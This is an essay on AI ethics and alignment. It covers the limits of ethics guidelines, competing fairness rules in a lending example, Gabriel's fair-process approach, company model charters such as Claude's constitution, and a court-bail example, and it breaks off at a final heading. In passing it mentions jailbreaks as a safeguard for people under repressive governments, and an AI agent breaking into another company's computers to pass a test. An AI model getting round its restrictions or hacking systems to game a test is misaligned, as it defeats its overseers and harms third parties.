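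Abandoning the research would not solve this, and Ball and Hackemann oppose doing so. They point to suicides that followed conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and expect worse harm as systems act with less supervision. A government that cannot make models censor themselves can also ban them. Unreliable models are poor protection for the public. When Grok's hidden instructions told it to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler, and this did not protect users from whoever had written the instructions.

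However, unreliability deters some abuses. A ruler who can't predict what automated police would do has a reason to keep human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Ball and Hackemann mention a related view that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance for people under repressive governments. Better alignment would remove both protections. Defenders should concede this, because their argument from necessity applies to a dictatorship as much as to a citizens' assembly.

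Their best answer is that technical work can also help to expose abuse. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that outsiders can run, without the developer's help, to find which information a model suppresses and which political views it favours. They also want developers to open their alignment data to independent auditors, and enough competition that users can choose another model. Such tests would give the public some protection that making models more obedient cannot. But the Chinese regulator also tests models, with tens of thousands of questions. A test helps the public only if people outside the government and the company can see the results and have a say in what counts as failing.

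## The case against ethical theory as a guide to AI

Testing whether an AI system behaves well requires deciding what counts as failure, which is partly a moral question. Moral philosophers offer two main kinds of help. Ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, are attempts to explain what makes actions right or wrong in general. Lists of principles, the form most published AI guidelines take, name things that matter, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, without explaining how to weigh them against each other.

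Critics make four complaints about this work and often treat them as one. They say that principles are too abstract to decide real cases, that nothing enforces them, that companies choose the ones that suit them, and that people disagree too much about morality for engineers to build any theory into a machine. The last is a problem for ethical theory itself, while the others mostly concern lists of principles and the companies that publish them.

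### Two fair ways to lend the same money

Suppose a lender has enough money for 90 loans and receives 200 applications, half from the north of a city and half from the south. An AI model gives each applicant a high or a low score. On both sides of the city, 80 per cent of applicants with high scores would repay a loan, and 60 per cent of those with low scores would. High scores go to 60 of the 100 applicants in the north but only 30 of the 100 in the south, mainly because the model gives higher scores to people with long borrowing histories and banks avoided the south for decades.

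The lender has promised to be fair, but two of its managers disagree about what that requires. Ana wants to lend to everybody with a high score, because she thinks people who are equally likely to repay should get the same answer. Ben wants to lend to 45 applicants from each side, because he thinks southerners should not suffer for the banks' past behaviour. In the north he would draw lots among the people with high scores. In the south he would lend to all 30 people with high scores and draw lots among the rest for the other 15 loans.

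| | Ana's rule | Ben's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the north | 60 | 45 |
| Loans in the south | 30 | 45 |
| Expected defaults | 18 | 21 |
| Chance of a loan for a northerner who would repay | 67% | 50% |
| Chance of a loan for a southerner who would repay | 36% | 50% |

Under Ana's rule, a southerner who would repay is little more than half as likely to get a loan as a northerner who would. Ben's rule makes those chances equal, but it turns away 15 northerners with high scores and lends to 15 southerners with low ones. To satisfy both ideas of fairness, the lender would have to ignore the scores and choose 45 people at random from each side, which would lead to about 28 defaults.

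### Too abstract to decide the case

A principle can guide a decision only if it favours one of the options. "Lend fairly" fits both Ana's rule and Ben's, so whoever chooses between them must rely on something other than the principle.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI guidelines rely on what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can sincerely and reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. The conflict stays hidden until somebody tries to apply the words. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the detailed rules that people derive from it, so each step from principle to working system needs its own defence.

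Surveys of published guidelines support him. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, most of them less than three years old. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them, and documents that used the same word made different recommendations. Some asked developers to disclose source code, while others asked for information about data or a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

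Later collections are larger. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* covers 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, of which 82.5 per cent mention transparency and 75.5 per cent mention fairness. *Governing AI in the World of Work* covers 245 guidelines. Each team classified documents in its own way, so small differences from the 2019 figures mean little. Still, no principle appears in every guideline.

Researchers have also tried to make the principles measurable. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) collected 791 proposed measures for eleven principles from 257 papers, so these ideas can be made precise. But the lender still has to choose between two rules that are already precise.

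Medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but Mittelstadt argues that it is better equipped to apply them. Doctors seldom consult the principles directly. They follow hospital policies, precedents and professional codes, which the profession has revised over a long history, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Doctors also share the aim of helping the patient, and they can lose their licences. AI developers have no comparable history, shared aim, proven methods for applying principles or strong system of accountability. The lender's engineers work for its shareholders, and nobody at the company has a professional duty to put a southern applicant first.

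Abstraction is a more serious problem for lists of principles than for theories. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* cites the philosophers Clouser and Gert, who complained that the principles of medical ethics were "merely names" for things to consider and needed a theory to connect them. A utilitarian could choose between Ana and Ben by asking how a loan or a refusal would affect each person's life, and whether the benefits of Ben's rule were worth three more defaults. The lender probably lacks the facts to answer, but with the theory it would at least know which facts it needs.

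### Nothing makes anyone comply

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether such documents affect decisions about AI. He answered, "No, most often not". People reliably follow an expensive rule only if they already want to or if breaking it would cost them more. Companies that break a guideline risk little beyond some damage to their reputation, and the market rewards them for speed and profit. Guidelines will therefore seldom change what companies do when good conduct is expensive. Hagendorff borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". For example, if a lender's staff agree to adopt an ethical rule and the finance director drops it a month later to avoid extra defaults, the lender faces no penalty.

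Guidelines also tend to be unclear about who should act. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) analysed 6,935 statements in 87 guidelines and found that they mostly left the responsibility of developers and deployers implied. A statement such as "lending systems should be fair" doesn't specify whom a rejected applicant should hold responsible. Even a body with a clear task may have no power. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, cites an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop any project.

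Hagendorff and Munn both cite an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas. About half read a short version of the code of ethics from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and could open the full text. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation, among either students or professionals.

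Hagendorff concludes from this that such codes have almost no effect, but the experiment cannot establish that. On some questions, the code had little room to improve the answers. For example, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late at work rather than take company data home on a personal hard drive. On other questions, the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. When asked about collecting users' data, 28 per cent of the students who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not. That gap could be chance or a real effect. The control group had also just read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. It also measured only what people said they would do.

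A side result may be more useful. None of the nineteen students who mentioned Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was willing to write software that evades a test, while some of the other students were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that famous cases might influence developers where codes of ethics do not. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, but the idea fits the history of medical ethics.

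More recent claims about the effect of guidelines sometimes rest on old evidence. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that guidelines have changed the design of AI systems, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 article, which presents an argument, not measurements. In 2018, a code could affect software only through the people who read it, but Anthropic and OpenAI now use such documents to train models, so a principle can influence a system even if it persuades no engineer.

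Pressure from employees sometimes works too. Hagendorff mentions that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military programme, after its staff protested, although he notes that the company may have been protecting its reputation.

Weak enforcement is a good reason to want laws, but it is not an objection to moral philosophy. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, observes that there is no legal demand to be ethical. But the people who argued that it was wrong to send young children into coal mines were right even when no law prohibited it.

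### Companies choose what suits them

Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics committees to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Ethics shopping, which Cugurullo also criticized, means picking convenient principles; Munn takes the term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Both accusations assume that companies can choose their own principles and will prefer ones that are easy to meet. Critics add that lawmakers feel less need to act when companies appear to be regulating themselves. If the critics are right, publishing principles can leave the public less protected. *Ethics as attention to context* says that ethics appeals to companies because they treat it as a softer kind of law that gives them more freedom.

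If the lender already lends by score, it can adopt Ana's definition of fairness, change nothing, and truthfully announce that it has a fairness policy. Munn makes the same point about vague words such as "justice", which a company can define to fit its existing plans.

Hagendorff's comparison provides some evidence of selective attention. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and engineers can address all three at least partly with software. Only two guidelines discussed protection for whistleblowers, and only one discussed hidden problems such as energy use and badly paid data labelling. Commercial self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because guidelines from governments and universities often had the same gaps, and those from industry covered 9.1 topics on average, not many fewer than the 10.5 in guidelines from science.

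*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about alignment have a similar problem. It says the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligned them with human values, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

A company could also choose an ethical theory that suits it, perhaps by hiring a philosopher who already agrees with the company. This would be a reason to distrust the company, but it would not show that the theory was false. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns against dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it.

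### No agreed theory to encode

Even if the lender were sincere, a court could hold it to its word, and both managers had stated their rules precisely, Ana and Ben would still disagree. Anyone who builds values into a machine has to choose one account of them over others. Informed and reasonable people disagree about which account is right, and they have no agreed way to settle it. If engineers have no right to impose a disputed account on everyone else, they have no right to encode any ethical theory.

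This is the strongest of the four objections to moral philosophy. It seems to apply to lists of principles too. Many organisations endorse them, but Mittelstadt warns against confusing "high-level compromise" with real consensus. When the lender replaces the word "fairness" with Ana's rule, it loses Ben's support. People who write principles often have to choose between keeping everyone's agreement and giving useful guidance.

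However, Ana and Ben would disagree about only 30 of the 200 applicants. Both would condemn a lender that approved northerners with low scores and refused southerners with high ones. Engineers can build in what both accept without deciding whose theory is correct, and Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment requires no more than that. For the 30 disputed applicants, the lender could use a fair process of the kind Gabriel recommends.

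Alignment researchers have mostly continued their work without settling the question. Smart and colleagues, half of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They started from four influential papers and collected later work that cited them, favouring the most cited. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used people's preferences as a substitute, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values a system should follow. They argue that these researchers have adopted an economic theory of value by default, in which each person has stable preferences and a system should satisfy them as far as possible.

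The lender could easily do the same by training its model on raters' choices between pairs of loan decisions. If most of the raters thought like Ana, the model would learn something close to her rule, even though nobody had defended it. Outsiders might not know how many raters the lender had used, since only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number.

These percentages are inexact, because the two people who read each paper agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. The sample also ends before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution. Some researchers left values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper that aimed only to prevent "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" and assumed that this did not require answering hard philosophical questions. That may be reasonable for a system whose main duty is to avoid disaster, but a lending model has to choose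 90 people. The study supports thinking harder about values more than it supports giving up on ethical theory, and Smart and colleagues want researchers to consider richer accounts from philosophy, psychology and anthropology.

### What a published principle can do

Some defenders of guidelines accept much of this criticism. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) discusses two uses for principles. The more familiar use is as a starting point for writing specific rules, and Seger concedes that the usual complaints apply to it. She puts more weight on how principles affect professional culture. She wants them to accompany outside regulation because developers who already share certain values are more likely to take rules seriously. At the lender, an engineer who notices that southerners who would repay have a 36 per cent chance of a loan may find it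 easier to speak up if the company has publicly committed itself to fairness. Munn doubts that a code can do much in a company whose culture is already bad.

In a reply to Munn, the philosopher Björn Lundgren agrees that guidelines are toothless by themselves, but thinks laws and standards can supply the enforcement. One example he gives is the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that their products meet European requirements. He also points out that when two groups differ and predictions are imperfect, some reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so no guideline could demand them all. In his view, a good guideline should make companies choose among them, act on their choice and announce it. He cites one with over 70 detailed requirements. It tells developers to balance a system's performance against how well they can explain its decisions, and advises that performance may matter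 more in health care and explanation more in policing.

Making principles specific answers much of the complaint about abstraction. Nobody could show that a lender had broken a promise to "lend fairly", but a journalist with a list of loans could check a promise to lend to equal numbers of people on both sides of a city. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) recommends a similar check inside companies, with auditors comparing a system with the company's declared principles before its release.

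Lundgren also accuses Munn of cherry-picking bad guidelines, and shows that better ones already include several of Munn's preferred remedies, such as audits and consultation with minorities. But a guideline that calls for audits is not evidence that anyone carries them out. Announcing a choice also doesn't help customers much if every lender has made the same one, a limitation Lundgren partly concedes.

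Munn's remedies do not avoid the moral question either. An auditor who examines the lender for bias will find the gap between 67 and 36 per cent under Ana's rule and must then decide whether it is unfair. If the lender has published the rule, the auditor can confirm that the lender followed it, but a southerner who would have repaid can still ask why the lender chose it.

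## The defence of moral philosophy

Defenders of moral philosophy argue that political critics of AI depend on moral justifications, whether or not they supply them. A rejected borrower who asks why a lender chose its rule wants a justification of the same kind. Defenders also point out that philosophers have long studied power, and that some who work on AI no longer look for one true moral theory to build into machines.

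### The moral premise in a political complaint

Cugurullo complained that AI companies underpay the workers who help to train their systems. Written out as an argument, a complaint like his has three steps:

1. A company pays people two dollars an hour to label violent images, and earns far more from the results.
2. It is wrong to profit from people's poverty in this way.
3. The company is therefore acting wrongly.

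Payroll records can establish step 1 but not step 2. Without step 2, the company can reply that the workers agreed to the job and are better off with it. Moral philosophers have long debated whether a bargain can wrong someone who accepts it and gains from it. The complaint about rule by a few has the same structure. A few executives do decide which models to build, but calling their power illegitimate requires a view about who is entitled to decide, since hardly anyone objects when a few surgeons decide how to operate.

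Critics who dismiss AI ethics often rely on moral premises themselves. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls work on value alignment "cargo cult ethics" and a distraction from legal regulation. Tafani objects that technology companies have replaced "public issues of structural injustice" with science fiction and escaped democratic control. This objection is itself moral and persuades only readers who think injustice matters.

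A Marxist can answer that the critique needs no moral theory, because "exploitation" is a measurement. If a labeller works ten hours, and her wages buy goods that take four hours to produce, the other six hours are surplus labour and the rate of exploitation is 6/4, or 150 per cent. Marx wrote in *Capital* that an employer who pays the full value of a day's labour power and gets more out of it is lucky but does the seller no injustice. On this reading, he was explaining how capitalism works and why workers, acting in their own interest, will resist it.

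This works as an explanation, but it gives the employer an equally good reason to resist the workers, and it gives a well-paid reader with no stake in the conflict no reason to take the workers' side. Marx does not always sound neutral, either. Elsewhere in *Capital* he compares the capitalist to a conqueror who buys goods from the conquered with money stolen from them. The measurement fits unpaid data especially badly. Someone who posts holiday photographs that a company later uses for training has sold no labour, so the formula has no wage to divide by. Anyone who calls this exploitation needs a different account of exploitation, and has to explain why free use of the website was not fair compensation.

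A better reply for Marxists is internal criticism, which judges a company by its own standards. OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity. A critic can show that badly paid labellers are part of humanity and benefit little, without defending any moral view of her own. But this criticism would not work against a company that had only ever promised to enrich its shareholders.

The argument about premises therefore succeeds, but it establishes less than some philosophers might like, because accepting a moral premise doesn't require a moral theory. People could know that slavery was wrong without choosing between utilitarianism and its rivals, and a critic of AI companies can use step 2 without reading any philosophy. She needs philosophy when somebody disputes step 2 with a serious argument, as the owner of the free website would.

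### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies use ethical language to avoid regulation. She argued that some of their critics had made the opposite mistake, which she called ethics bashing, by reducing ethics to the boards, codes and slogans that companies had created in its name. She traced this mistake to three misunderstandings, in which critics see moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions.

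For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into which policies are better. That inquiry does not commit anyone to self-regulation, and it can lead to the conclusion that a company should abolish its ethics board. Tobacco companies once paid for research that played down the dangers of smoking, but giving up on epidemiology would have been a poor response, since epidemiologists had discovered those dangers. Organising does not replace the inquiry, since data labellers who form a union still have to decide whether to demand higher pay, a veto over certain tasks or an end to the work.

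The comparison with tobacco also reveals a weakness in Bietti's defence. Inquiry is clearly different from public relations in principle, but companies employ some of the inquirers. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter that asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry, as some already do. Disclosure would help readers judge a paper, but it would do less about industry's influence on the choice of subject. A philosopher at an AI company might write excellent papers about which requests a model should refuse and never ask whether the company should be building the model. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) proposes an alliance between AI ethics and disciplines such as political economy and critical theory. This would be a partial remedy, because people in those disciplines do ask that kind of question.

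Harcourt (2026), a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticising AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Cugurullo would probably agree about the responsibility but object to the word "our", since he thinks a small minority made the important choices.

### What philosophers say about power

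In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) writes that "power is everywhere, and is not necessarily bad." Parents and judges have power too, so a critic who shows that AI companies are powerful has not yet shown that anything is wrong. In Lazar's account, one person has power over another if she can significantly affect his interests, his options, or his beliefs and desires, and he cannot do the same to her. Her power is greater the more she can affect him, the more of his life she can affect, and the more people she has power over.

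AI can increase all three. A lender that can remotely disable a leased car after one missed payment has more power over the driver than a lender that must send debt collectors. Lazar also explains how tiny influences on many people can add up. If ten million voters are each equally likely to choose either of two parties, and a search engine raises everyone's chance of choosing one of them from 50 to 50.1 per cent, that party can expect to win by 20,000 votes, though no voter would notice the influence.

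Lazar thinks such power needs special justification even when its holders do good. It can interfere with people's freedom, it places some people above others who should be their equals, and it takes decisions about shared life away from the community. He therefore asks whether people use power for the right ends, in the right way, and with the right authority. The right way includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them contest decisions. In his view, those who try to "align" language models or make them "safe" tend to consider only the ends.

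Lazar's best example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could work with human contact tracers, which might have required a central database of whom people had met. The apps could work well only through a Bluetooth system built by Google and Apple, and the companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not assist the human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made the decision for everyone, when it belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

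This is very close to the political critique, and it comes from inside moral and political philosophy. But Lazar disagrees with Cugurullo on one important point. He argues that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases, without assuming that either is conscious. On this view, control of AI behaviour could fail while a few companies remain powerful.

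Johannes Himmelreich made a similar case about self-driving cars in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020). Writers on the subject had mostly tried to work out how the cars should behave from a moral theory or by surveying the public. Himmelreich thought both methods overlooked that people have to make these decisions together. Political philosophers would also ask how to live with reasonable disagreement, how much people should be able to decide for themselves, and who has legitimate authority. Even if everyone in a city approved of the distance a manufacturer's cars kept from cyclists, the manufacturer might have no right to set it.

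Gabriel reached a related conclusion about justice in a 2022 essay, arguing that when AI becomes part of society's main institutions, its use must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

Philosophers have been better at asking these questions than at answering them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with merits such as accuracy and fairness. It also finds that the main philosophical theories of a legitimate state, which appeal to consent, public reason or democratic authorisation, do not apply well to automated systems. Philosophers also disagree about remedies. Himmelreich, who also questioned manufacturers' authority, opposed calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI in *Against "Democratizing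 AI"* (2022), so a person can accept that legitimacy matters without accepting Cugurullo's remedy.

### Principles without a true theory

Sceptics say that engineers have no right to encode a disputed moral theory. Gabriel agrees, and would even if someone had found the correct one. Its discoverers could not prove it to everyone by evidence and argument, so reasonable people would still disagree. Building the theory into a powerful technology would force it on them, which he thinks could become a form of domination. He instead asks which principles, specifically for AI, people could accept while keeping their different religions and philosophies, and he considers three ways of finding them.

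People can look for principles they already share for different reasons. Some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Rights against violence have the widest support, but they rule out certain acts and give little guidance about what a system should do otherwise. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Gabriel also notes that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine.

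People can also imagine choosing rules from behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, beliefs or place in society. Since nobody could tailor the rules to suit themselves, the result should be fair. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this approach in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to still endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did.

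Finally, a society can combine people's actual views, for instance by voting, though Arrow's proof applies here too.

Gabriel and Keeling turned the idea into an account of alignment itself in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They reject two popular targets, following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", as incomplete and badly justified. For example, a landlord might ask an AI assistant to write to a tenant who is behind with the rent. The assistant might truthfully write that she has fourteen days to pay, but leave out her legal right to ask for more time. It would have followed the landlord's intentions, helped him and written nothing false, but the landlord and tenant would disagree about whether the omission harms her.

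Gabriel and Keeling think that an AI system's conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects, including people who never chose to use it. They would align the system with principles produced by a fair process. In the case of the letter, representatives of landlords and tenants might agree that any demand for rent must mention legal rights that could change what the recipient does. An assistant that followed this principle might annoy some landlords, but its developer could defend it to both sides without asking either to adopt the other's values. The principle could also differ between settings. A letter between two companies' lawyers would not need to mention these rights.

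### Whether the dispute merely moves

Großmann objects that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. The veil of ignorance shows how serious the objection is. In the earlier example, one policy leaves two people with well-being of 9 and 2, and the other leaves both with 5. Someone behind the veil, with an equal chance of being either person, would get 5.5 on average under the unequal policy and is certain of 5 under the equal one. The economist John Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the higher average. Rawls thought she would protect herself against the worst position. They accepted nearly the same procedure but disagreed about its result, for much the same reasons that utilitarians and Rawlsians disagree without it.

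The studies by Weidinger and colleagues suggest that many people lean towards Rawls, but Gabriel himself insists that what people choose does not establish what they ought to choose, so the studies cannot settle the matter.

Fairness is also disputed when one person's claim is stronger than another's. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* begins from Gabriel's approach and adds the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two families need the only vacant flat and one has twice as strong a claim, a housing office could give that family the flat. It could also hold a lottery in which the stronger claim wins two times out of three, so that the other family still has a chance. The choice matters more when every office in a city uses the same model, because without a lottery, a family that the model ranks slightly too low would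 lose at every office.

Moving a dispute from moral theory to procedure can still be progress. Two neighbours who will never agree about religion may agree that neither should judge a lawsuit between them. People often accept a vote or a jury's verdict that they think is mistaken, but they would be much less willing to accept an opponent's moral theory. Not every process needs approval from an earlier fair process. Countries have written constitutions at conventions that excluded most of the population, and later corrected some of the results by amendment. Gabriel includes a similar check by requiring that people continue to endorse the principles after seeing how they work.

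The objection still applies to whoever chooses the process. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, and PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* lists Google as Keeling's employer, though this doesn't weaken their arguments. But if several processes are arguably fair, a company that can choose among them can pick the one most likely to produce the principles it wanted. That would be ethics shopping for processes instead of principles. For the process to be fair, someone other than the company needs to convene it.

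### Three charters and their authors

Three large companies have written charters for their models, and philosophers wrote part of at least one. Each company puts something different first.

| Charter | Authors | What comes first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic | Human oversight, ahead of wider ethical principles | Anthropic uses it in training |
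| Model Spec, revised October 2026 | OpenAI | Faithfulness to human intent, within limits OpenAI sets | OpenAI uses the Spec in training and testing |
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct, September 2026 | Microsoft AI | Human control, ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task | Draft, meant to guide models from 2027 |

All three companies rank some form of human direction above the model's own view of what would be best. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. OpenAI gave a more political reason in March 2026. It wants to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It argued that if its models obeyed only instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

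Liberal philosophers have often argued in this way that authorities should leave people to pursue their own aims. But OpenAI cannot avoid making moral judgements, since it decides which harms are serious enough to override a user. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October revision, also asked its models to use more judgement, because they increasingly face situations that their instructions do not cover. OpenAI arranged the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

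Those values would help the tenant only if the model gave them enough weight. The landlord has a place in OpenAI's chain of command because he is the user, but the tenant has none, so her interests count only through values such as care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. It complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The rent letter is a difficult case because faithfulness to the landlord and care for the tenant suggest different letters.

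Microsoft released its draft on 14 September, and it is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the code would require a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would not have broken into another company's computers to pass a test.

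The main objection to the charters is that a company writes the rules for a product that millions of other people must live with, whereas the word "constitution" means rules that a people gives its government. By Lazar's standard, a charter could have admirable ends and careful procedures and still lack authority, as the contact-tracing system did. The companies can reply that a model has to behave in some way, so its developer has to choose how, and a published choice is easier to criticise than a secret one. They can add that newspapers and theatres also set their own rules, and nobody expects the public to vote on them.

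That reply is convincing for a small company with a poetry app. Lazar argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. A company whose model drafts letters, answers medical questions and sorts job applications across a country is much more like a public institution than a theatre is. Competition helps customers more than it helps the tenant, because the landlord chooses the assistant. Having a government write the rules instead would not necessarily be better, because censors can use the same training methods.

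*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests a standard somewhere between private rule and a public vote on every principle. Unelected officials already make many disputed moral decisions, and people seem to have good reason to accept these decisions if the officials are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that the people affected can challenge. The charters, particularly Anthropic's, give some reasons. But a charter's general explanation does not tell the tenant why her letter left out her right to more time, give her anywhere to appeal, or put the company under democratic oversight.

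## What each discipline takes for granted

Engineers, philosophers and political critics often disagree about AI because they are trained to look for different faults. In an imaginary example, a county buys a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss the next hearing. The judge sees the program's recommendation, then releases the defendant until trial, sets bail or orders detention. The county wants equal treatment for two districts, the wealthy hill and the poorer harbour, so its engineers adjust the program until it recommends releasing 80% of the people from each district who would return to court.

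### The engineer's black box

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer science students typically learn about abstraction on their first day. Students learn to treat a system as a black box, described only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This habit lets an engineer reuse a method for predicting missed hearings to predict unpaid loans. Selbst and colleagues, who had worked on fair machine learning themselves, argue that the habit fails when the aim is fairness, because fairness is a property of the whole court, not of the program.

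Suppose the judge accepts every recommendation to release someone from the hill but rejects a quarter of those for people from the harbour. Of every 100 people from each place who would have returned, the court releases 80 from the hill and 60 from the harbour. The program still meets the engineers' guarantee, but the court does not treat the defendants equally.

Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap and describe other traps that come from the same habit. A program that is fair in one court may be unfair in another. Judges may change how they work once they have a score, perhaps deferring to it because it looks rigorous. A formula may also leave out part of what people mean by fairness. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, while firing her for poor work may not be, though she loses her job either way. The judge might likewise detain one man because he has fled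 before and another because of his accent. Both appear in the county's data as "detained", so no measure based only on outcomes can distinguish them.

Finally, designers may never ask whether the court needs a program. If harbour residents miss hearings because they cannot get to the courthouse, the county might do better to pay for a bus.

Abstraction also has an advantage. Because the engineers tested the program separately, the county can tell that the gap of 20 comes from the judge. If it had looked only at final decisions, it could easily have blamed the software. Selbst and colleagues accept that abstraction is essential and that nobody can model everything around a program. They recommend including at least one social element, which here could mean recording how often judges reject recommendations. That would expose the judge's bias, but an engineer who starts from a program and works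 outwards is still unlikely to recommend a bus.

### The philosopher's single decision

Analytic philosophers, who value precise definitions and step-by-step argument, often start from a principle or a single decision. They might ask whether a judge may jail an unconvicted woman because people like her have missed hearings. A utilitarian would add up the good and bad effects of jailing her. A deontologist would ask whether jailing her violates her rights or the judge's duties to her, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a just judge would do.

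These questions raise a problem that no improvement to the program can settle. Even with an accurate score and an impartial judge, the woman would be in jail for something she had not yet done. But a philosopher who starts with her case can easily overlook what led to it, such as who chose to buy a program and why harbour residents miss more hearings. It is also hard to see the combined effect of many decisions from one case. Each detention might be defensible even if together they leave a whole district short of wages. This narrow focus is a common habit among philosophers rather than a limit of philosophy, since Lazar and Himmelreich ask about power and institutions.

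### The critic's search for interests

Researchers in science and technology studies examine how people and technologies shape each other. Selbst and colleagues draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who traced a technology's development to what different groups wanted from it. Several versions of a technology compete until the influential groups consider their problem solved. The version that wins may not be the best, and sometimes a group "solves" the problem by redefining it.

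In the county, officials want fewer missed hearings, the company wants a program it can sell to other courts, and defendants want to go home. If the officials and the company agree that the 80 per cent rule makes the program fair, they will consider the matter settled, although nobody has asked the defendants. People can also use new technology to continue old disputes. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them to continue a struggle over authority. A Marxist would also ask about ownership and work, such as whether the county bought the program to employ fewer court staff.

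Both approaches mostly explain machines by what people want, although some sociologists, such as Bruno Latour, give machines a more active role. The two approaches reveal choices that engineers tend to take as given, but they are less useful for finding faults that benefit nobody. If the program counted defendants as missing hearings that the court had cancelled, the company would be embarrassed, the county would pay to jail people it meant to release, and the defendants would suffer most. A study of interests might explain why nobody checked the records, but somebody would still have to read them to find the error.

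### How separate the fields are

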